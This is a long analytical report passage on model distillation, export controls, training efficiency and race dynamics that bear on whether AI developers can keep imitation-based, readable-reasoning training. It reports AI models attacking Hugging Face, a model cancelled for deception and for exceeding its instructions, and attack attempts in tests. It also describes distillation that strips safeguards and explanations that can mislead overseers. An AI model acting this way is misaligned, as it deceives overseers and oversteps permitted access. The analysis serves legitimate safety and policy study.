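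China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had addressed part of the issue earlier in the R1 paper, writing that the pretraining data for R1's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added such text on purpose.

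Large-scale copying probably took place, since Anthropic describes specific campaigns in detail and the agencies reached a similar conclusion. It is much less certain how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls against China, and outsiders cannot examine the account data behind its attributions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

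Not every exchange becomes a training example, because some of the traffic was used to serve customers, clean data or grade answers. Still, Alibaba's alleged total is almost 190 times the number of samples in DeepSeek's distillation experiment. Anthropic also says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three American rivals were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that US authorities estimate copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, which gives the companies a financial reason to cooperate. This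 cooperation protects each company's lead over outsiders, so it is weak evidence that the same companies could agree to give up a profitable training method.

### Whether a copy keeps the safety of imitation

A student model trained by distillation imitates a teacher that was shaped by rewards. If it learned perfectly, it would produce every text as often as its teacher does, so its output would be just as far from human text even though it never received a reward. On a task that can be passed only with a deceptive shortcut, a perfect student would take the shortcut as often as its teacher. Filtering could make this worse, because if the student's developer keeps only the teacher's answers that pass the check, the training data for that task will consist entirely of shortcuts.

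Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation is much weaker when a model imitates another AI system, because the argument relies on what people have done and would do. The model learns to do whatever that system would do, and there is no comparable record of how AI systems behave when they have the chance to take control. A developer that avoided reinforcement learning for safety reasons could stay fairly close to the frontier by copying its rivals' models, but it would also copy the results of the training it was trying to avoid.

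Copying a stronger model keeps some benefits of imitation. Developers can search the teacher's text for deception before they train on it, whereas with reinforcement learning they find out which strategies the reward favoured only after the model has begun to use them. The student's reasoning may also be about as readable as its teacher's. For example, a model trained on R1's text can learn to reason in one language, as R1 does, without the reward that taught R1 to do so.

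Readable reasoning is less reassuring if the student model learned it from explanations written after the answer was known. Anthropic says that in the February campaign, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them. The resulting explanations are plausible but may not match how the teacher model reached the answers. A student trained on them might write explanations from which an overseer can learn little about what it is doing.

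A model trained on another model's answers also lacks the safeguards that run alongside the original. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. R1 alone gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time, but only 4.3% of the time with a separate risk control system, which mostly made it refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that copying can reproduce a model's core capabilities without the accompanying safety measures. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

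Some of the alleged copying used Claude to support reinforcement learning rather than as a model to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as the reward. Other laboratories used Claude to write practice tasks for their models or to build training environments. A follower can thus use a stronger model to make reinforcement learning cheaper as well as to replace it.

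### How the fear of copying discourages readable reasoning

A model's written reasoning is so useful for training a student model that its developer has a commercial reason to hide it. Pachocki calls preventing distillation "a secondary reason" for hiding the chain of thought in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He writes that the main reason was to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good, so that it would remain useful for monitoring. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful for training.

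If a developer hides the reasoning text from customers, it can still read the text itself, but customers and independent researchers can no longer check the raw reasoning. Latent reasoning would prevent the developer from reading it too. Kahn notes that obscuring part of a model's chain of thought can make the model harder to distil, which gives companies a reason besides efficiency to adopt designs like Astra's. There is no public evidence that this influenced Astra.

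Latent reasoning has limited value as a defence against copying if a company already withholds its model's chain of thought. A student model can still learn from answers and actions, and MiniMax's February campaign concentrated on coding and tool use, where much of the useful information is in the model's visible actions. But withholding the text does not always work. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek both recovered some of Claude's hidden reasoning despite its protections. Each such leak makes latent reasoning more attractive, because it leaves no text to steal.

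Better protection could also push followers back toward reinforcement learning, since they learn less from answers alone. So far, though, they seem to have found it easier to copy a different model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards spoiled the results, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

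## Chinese labs under export controls

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than American developers, partly because the United States restricts what they can buy. They can try to keep up by copying stronger models or by training with less compute. If the chip shortage pushed them toward methods other than imitation, American export policy would add to the pressure on frontier AI to move away from imitation-based training. But most of the efficiency gains Chinese developers are known for reduce the compute needed for text prediction and don't replace it with another training method.

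### The gap in chips and the gap in models

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It matched Nvidia's leading H100 at AI calculations but had less than half the bandwidth for links between chips. The department restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The Trump administration paused H20 exports in April 2025 and then allowed them again after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to City Journal.

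Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was mapping this practice, which was legal, after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, drew attention to it. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, well under half the number of chips DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on.

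Smuggling has weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. By comparison, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has at most 286 megawatts of power for AI computing. The campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Domestic chip production is also far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

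The best current estimates give the United States seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine. New capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold gap corresponds to

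log 7 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years

of growth, and a ninefold gap to 2.4 years.

Chinese models are much less than two years behind. Most estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

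The gap is wider in some areas. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lead may reach nine months as controls tighten and American companies crack down on copying. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so comparisons of public models could understate the American lead.

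### Making text prediction cheaper

One explanation for the small gap in models is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, mainly through the design of the network and the way it handles numbers.

A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts in most layers and picks eight for each token, plus one that every token uses. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but a token passes through only 37 billion. Training computation depends on the active parameters, so 14.8 trillion tokens of text took about

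C = 6 · 37 billion · 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An ordinary model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 18 times as much compute. It would probably also have been more capable, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

A transformer caches data about earlier tokens, and this data can fill a chip's memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's V3 compresses it into a short list of numbers per layer and stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. DeepSeek calls the method multi-head latent attention, but it is unrelated to latent reasoning, and the model still writes out its steps.

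Sparse attention saves computation on long texts. Normally the last token of a 128,000-token text has to be compared with all the others. In DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, a small scoring network selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main network processes only those. The scoring network still scores every earlier token, but it requires little computation. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, notes that Z.ai has also adopted the method and that Moonshot has a related design for texts of up to a million tokens.

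Low-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits. V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Chan gives the example of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built to run with 4-bit numbers. A trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits and 500 at 4 bits. Rounding this coarsely can make a model worse, and much of the engineering goes into limiting that loss of quality.

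All of these methods work with the same next-token loss and the same human text. They make imitation-based training cheaper, so on their own they make it easier for a developer to stay with it. Chinese companies have used such savings to build larger models. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is more than four times as many as V3. Alibaba instead built a smaller model, Qwen3-Next, which it released in September 2025. Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba reported that it outperformed an earlier 32-billion-parameter model after less than a tenth of the training time.

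### What DeepSeek's training costs include

The figure that made DeepSeek famous is $5.6 million. In its technical report on V3, the company counted 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s and priced them at $2 each, a typical rental rate:

2.788 million · $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers over its history.

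V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, can explain most of the low cost of the training run itself. Llama 3.1 405B trained on a similar amount of text but uses all its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Its training took about 30.8 million GPU-hours, also 11 times as many. Google researchers had applied the mixture-of-experts design to language models in 2017, five years before the controls began.

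### Making reinforcement learning cheaper

DeepSeek's other well-known saving, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does help developers move away from imitation-based training. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in February 2024, is a form of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources.

The standard method at the time was proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI published in 2017. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Training then makes a token more probable if the answer earned more reward than the critic predicted. The critic is often as large as the model. With common settings, training a network takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 gigabytes and training a critic of the same size takes another 112.

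GRPO drops the critic. It gets each answer's advantage A by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Training then maximises

J = average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range. If ε is 0.2 and the answer was a good one, the model gains nothing more from a token once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps a single lucky answer from changing the model too much. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

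The method needs several attempts at every problem, and it gives every token in an answer the same credit, including useless ones. But it suits tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, where the reward comes only at the end.

| Method | What it saves | Does it move away from imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Computation per token | No |
| Compressed attention | Memory for long texts | No, but it makes long attempts cheaper |
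| Sparse attention | Computation on long texts | No, but it makes long attempts cheaper |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Memory and chip time | No |
| GRPO | The critic's memory and computation | Yes, by making a new training signal cheaper |

The architectural savings also help reinforcement learning indirectly. A model in training may generate millions of long attempts, and cache size and the computation attention requires limit how many a chip can produce at once.

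### Whether scarcity caused these advances

Chan told the committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese companies than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to their constraints. Read as a causal claim, this means that Chinese developers would have found these methods later, or not at all, if they could have bought as many chips as their American rivals. If the claim is true, the methods should address limits that the controls created, and Chinese efficiency should improve faster than the worldwide trend.

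The best evidence that export controls changed how a Chinese lab trained its models concerns the H800, a chip with bandwidth reduced to comply with American rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting each layer across several chips during training because the H800's reduced bandwidth made it inefficient. A company with H100s would not have needed this workaround, but it would still have reason to use compressed attention and GRPO, which save money on any chip.

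Evidence of the second kind is weaker. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, mostly before the controls existed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly fit this kind of trend, because training costs for a given ability were falling about fourfold a year and V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei leads a competitor and supports export controls, but his argument points to a real problem with the evidence. Chinese companies publish detailed technical reports, whereas the leading American ones rarely explain how they train. If an American company invented the same method a year earlier and kept it secret, the Chinese company would get the credit. Chan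 himself notes that American companies and chipmakers are also moving toward very low precision.

Prices give a rough indication of how efficient the American companies' unpublished methods are. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If only Chinese labs had a large efficiency advantage, Moonshot should be able to charge less than that. The comparison is imperfect, because a company short of chips has little reason to attract more customers with a low price.

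Another doubt is that DeepSeek may have trained V3 on chips it bought before the controls covered them, since it could buy H800s legally until October 2023. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why controls hardly prevent individual training runs: a manufacturer with limited production lines can still build one flagship product, but can't make it in large numbers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly finds that China had enough chips to match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000. On this view, Chinese companies stay close by concentrating their chips on a few important runs, which doesn't require exceptional inventiveness. Chan lists smuggling, renting and copying, along with efficiency, as likely reasons why Chinese companies trail so closely.

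Even where scarcity did drive invention, the controls may not have been the main cause of scarcity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Multiplying the two gives

4 · 1.6 = 6.4

which is close to the sevenfold gap in computing power. If the sanctions affected only prices, removing them would still leave a fourfold gap. They probably reduce spending as well, since companies can't spend money on chips nobody may sell them. But Chinese companies also have less to spend. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

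Scarcity probably influenced what Chinese researchers worked on. There is little evidence that it made them more inventive overall, and even less that export controls, rather than a shortage of money, did so.

### Whether scarcity favours leaving imitation

A company with few chips has reasons both to use more reinforcement learning and to use less. One reason to use more is that the early gains take little compute. DeepSeek's R1 was one of the best reasoning models of its time, and its training after pretraining took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's full training run. Reinforcement learning also suits the hardware that Chinese companies can get. The speed of generating attempts depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads memory faster than the H100 even though it has only about 15% of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. Attempts can also be generated in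 scattered data centres, because the machines don't need to exchange data constantly as they do in pretraining.

Further gains take much more computation, and Chinese companies seem to have followed American ones in scaling it up, though not as far. DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much computation as its pretraining, roughly double R1's share but far below the even split Ord attributed to Grok 4. In the same report, DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models. It attributes this to less total training computation and plans to close the gap with more pretraining. At least one company short of chips therefore wanted more imitation-based training as well as more reinforcement learning.

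The number of customers a company can serve may become another constraint. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. That requires enough chips to serve those users. Krywko's *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, but Moonshot does not automatically learn from what their customers do with it.

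The effect on latent reasoning depends on the design. Looped models, which use recurrent depth, are a poor fit for a company short of computing power because they reuse a small number of parameters many times for each token. A mixture of experts instead stores a very large number of parameters and uses each one rarely. Even so, some of the most extensive published work on looped models comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, which led the development of Ouro. By a rough count, training the larger Ouro model took less than a sixth of V3's pretraining computation, even with four loops per token. No Chinese developer has publicly described a looped model at frontier scale.

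Replacing written reasoning steps with latent ones looks more attractive when chips are scarce, because each answer then takes fewer steps. If the savings Zou and colleagues measured in their hybrid agents held for much larger models, a company that had to turn customers away could serve about three times as many with the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would save money too, but a company that can't buy more chips at any price would have a stronger reason to accept reasoning it can't read.

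## Whether a company or a state could afford to hold back

DeepSeek accepted a small loss of capability to keep R1's reasoning in one language. Giving up latent reasoning or large-scale reinforcement learning would probably reduce capability much more. A developer without rivals could decide based on whether the extra safety was worth the lost capability, but in a race the decision also depends on how far ahead the developer is and what its rivals do.

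### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest score wins:

score = c − s

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

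A team gains more by skipping precautions when µ is small, because taking risks can then decide the race. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that taking risks rarely changes who wins. A training method that greatly increases capability but reduces safety corresponds to a small µ.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any capabilities, even its own. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth e · s. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

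s = µ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

For example, take two developers with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, with µ = 2 and e = 1. The stronger one always wins, but its precautions depend on what the developers know:

| What each developer knows | Stronger developer's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(e · n) = 2/2 = 1 | 0% |
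| Only its own capability | c/(e · n − e + 1) = 1.2/2 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Both capabilities | lead/e = 0.3/1 = 0.3 | 70% |

When both developers' capabilities are known, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows if it wants to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, if it chose a safety level above 0.3, the weaker developer could overtake it by dropping precautions. At 0.3, the weaker developer would have to drop all its precautions just to draw level.

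Additional competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With µ = 2, e = 1 and full information, the average chance of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to 23%. More information also usually increases the danger, with some exceptions when enmity is low. Frontier companies are close to the full-information case, because they publish benchmark scores and their customers can compare models immediately. Secrecy might reduce the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also undermine the trust needed for an agreement.

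The model leaves out some important features of the AI industry. It has a single finish line, whereas a company that comes second with one model can still sell it and try again with the next. It also treats every precaution as a disadvantage, although customers may prefer a safer product. Its most useful implication for training methods is that developers should favour research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Work on making pretraining cheaper fits this description because it reduces what a developer gains by moving away from imitation-based training.

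### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that the situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

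The essay's example involves two countries that could build superintelligence. A country that rushes and builds it first expects a 50% chance of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, it expects 60%. If both hold back, the risk is 10%. Suppose each country values a world it leads at 1, a shared world at 0.7, a world its rival leads at 0.4, and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of being first. The expected values for one country are:

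| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 · 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.16)/2 = 0.33 |

Each country does best by doing the same as its rival, so this is a stag hunt. Holding back is the better choice if a country thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will hold back too. A country that expects its rival to defect can therefore start the race both wanted to avoid.

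If the extinction risks were a tenth as large, the same values would produce a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing alone would be worth 0.95, compared with 0.69 for mutual restraint. Each country would rush whatever it expected the other to do, and both would end up with 0.66. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doubts the risk may rush regardless and may not want a mutual slowdown.

Mutual restraint can sustain itself only if developers believe that abandoning imitation is dangerous, including to themselves, so the dispute over the safety of imitation matters in practice. Because the evidence for that danger is disputed, a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, is less likely over training methods than over building superintelligence as fast as possible.

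### What an efficiency gain is worth in time

A developer that forgoes an efficiency gain can catch up with its rivals' present models by waiting for other improvements. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, forgoing a gain of size k sets the developer back by

delay in months = 12 · log k / log g

The growth rate depends on which improvements the developer can still use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone have historically doubled efficiency about every eight months. Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year, which implies a doubling every six months. Most developers also keep adding chips. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows about 12-fold a year on older estimates. Combining Amodei's fourfold rate with Epoch AI's estimate that training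 computation grows about fivefold a year gives about 20-fold.

| What continues to improve | Growth per year | Delay from forgoing a 2-fold gain | Delay from forgoing a 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, older estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Algorithms, newer estimate | 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months |
| Effective compute, older estimate | 12-fold | 3.3 months | 11 months |
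| Effective compute, newer estimate | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 months |

The effective-compute rates apply to a company that can keep buying chips. A company whose supply is fixed has to rely on better algorithms, so the same loss of efficiency delays it about twice as long. Export controls may therefore make it harder for Chinese developers to choose a safer but less efficient method.

These delays are large compared with developers' leads. The leading Chinese models trail the best public American ones by about three or four months on combined indexes, and by up to nine months on the larger estimates. Forgoing a 2-fold gain would erase roughly the three-to-four-month lead, and forgoing a 10-fold gain would erase the nine-month one. Domestic competition may allow even less delay. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a three-month delay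 would cover about three releases.

A developer that is ahead can use its lead to spend more time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this without falling behind only until the lead is gone. How long the lead lasts depends on whether the safer method sets the developer back by a fixed number of months or slows the growth of its effective compute. If its effective compute grew 12-fold a year while its rivals' grew 20-fold, for example, it would lose about another two months of its lead each year.

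A company can also use the safer method without falling behind schedule by buying more computation. If it forgoes a 2-fold efficiency gain, it needs twice as much computation for the same result, which a rich company might afford for one model. But its rivals could use the same extra computation to build a more capable model, so spending more does not remove the competitive disadvantage.

### What developers have given up so far

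OpenAI accepted several delays for safety in the summer of 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

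OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its most capable models. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, which is the computation models use to generate text and take actions. Even if all of a developer's computation carried that overhead, the developer would lose three or four weeks of growth in effective compute, much less than it would lose by forgoing a 2-fold gain.

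In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited about a month longer for an improved Astra.

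The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept 48 of a possible 57.5 points of improvement, or 83%.

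Both decisions show that competing developers sometimes accept a loss for safety, but neither is comparable to giving up a general training method. GPT-6.1 was a single model, and OpenAI could apply what it learned to the next one. A company that gave up reinforcement learning or latent reasoning would be at a disadvantage with every later model. Customers would also have noticed the defects in GPT-6.1, so selling it might have damaged OpenAI's business. A model with unreadable reasoning can satisfy customers for years before anyone discovers a problem, if there is one.

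Moonshot gave up only a skill that most paying customers don't need. Reinforcement learning improves coding, mathematics and tool use, which they do pay for. Moonshot could also target that one skill because the model learns partly by imitation, so leaving out certain texts weakens certain skills. A developer cannot as easily remove one unwanted skill from a model that discovers its own methods by trial and error.

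### Whether a company can hold back alone

Many people in the industry think competition keeps a company from holding back. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Investors add to the pressure. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. OpenAI's experience partly supports the industry view. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that pausing training and evaluation set it back competitively. But OpenAI paused anyway, so it could bear the setback for a few weeks.

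*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds many cases in which people delayed or gave up technologies, including strategically promising ones that had seemed almost inevitable. It suggests that people underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. The essay does not conclude that restraint would be easy or wise for advanced AI. A training method may be harder to give up than a weapon or a power plant, because a developer can adopt it by changing software that outsiders never see.

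A more optimistic view is that some safety work pays for itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that every leading company spends far too little on alignment, even from a selfish point of view. He expects that moving resources from capabilities to safety would, up to a point, increase adoption and sales. On this view, the first part of the safety tax is negative, and competition should encourage developers to do that much safety work.

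This argument works better for good behaviour than for readable reasoning. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests. Astra never did, yet its reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Customers can reward a company for a model that stays within its instructions, but they have less reason to care whether the developer can read the model's reasoning. Commercial pressure can therefore favour a better-behaved model and still reduce the readability that imitation provides.

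In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If this became standard practice, it would make reinforcement learning, which departs from imitation, more expensive without affecting ordinary pretraining. The added expense would depend on how strong the evidence had to be.

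Other people in the industry want a way for everyone to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. According to a count that Mowshowitz reprints, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

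Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) set different conditions for restraint. In akrolsmir's copy, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could feasibly coordinate and worries more about a race with China. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

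The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms, including that the companies want rules to protect them from competitors and are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The second criticism has some force, as OpenAI's pause showed, but a company that stops its own work does not stop its rivals. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was open to slowing down and coordinating with other developers, but that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that shifting the company's focus to safety would mean giving something up but would be worth it.

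The statement is good evidence that people who build frontier models feel competitive pressure and want relief from it. It is weaker evidence that they would give up a training method, because it is about the speed of AI research, and someone could sign it and still expect to use every available method.

### What governments could do

A government can hold every domestic developer to the same safety requirements, so that none falls behind the others by complying. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of regulation. Competition between countries is harder to address, because no authority can impose rules on all of them as a government can on its companies.

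The American government has held back American companies' models before. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. These measures restricted who could use the models, but they show that the government will accept some commercial cost for security.

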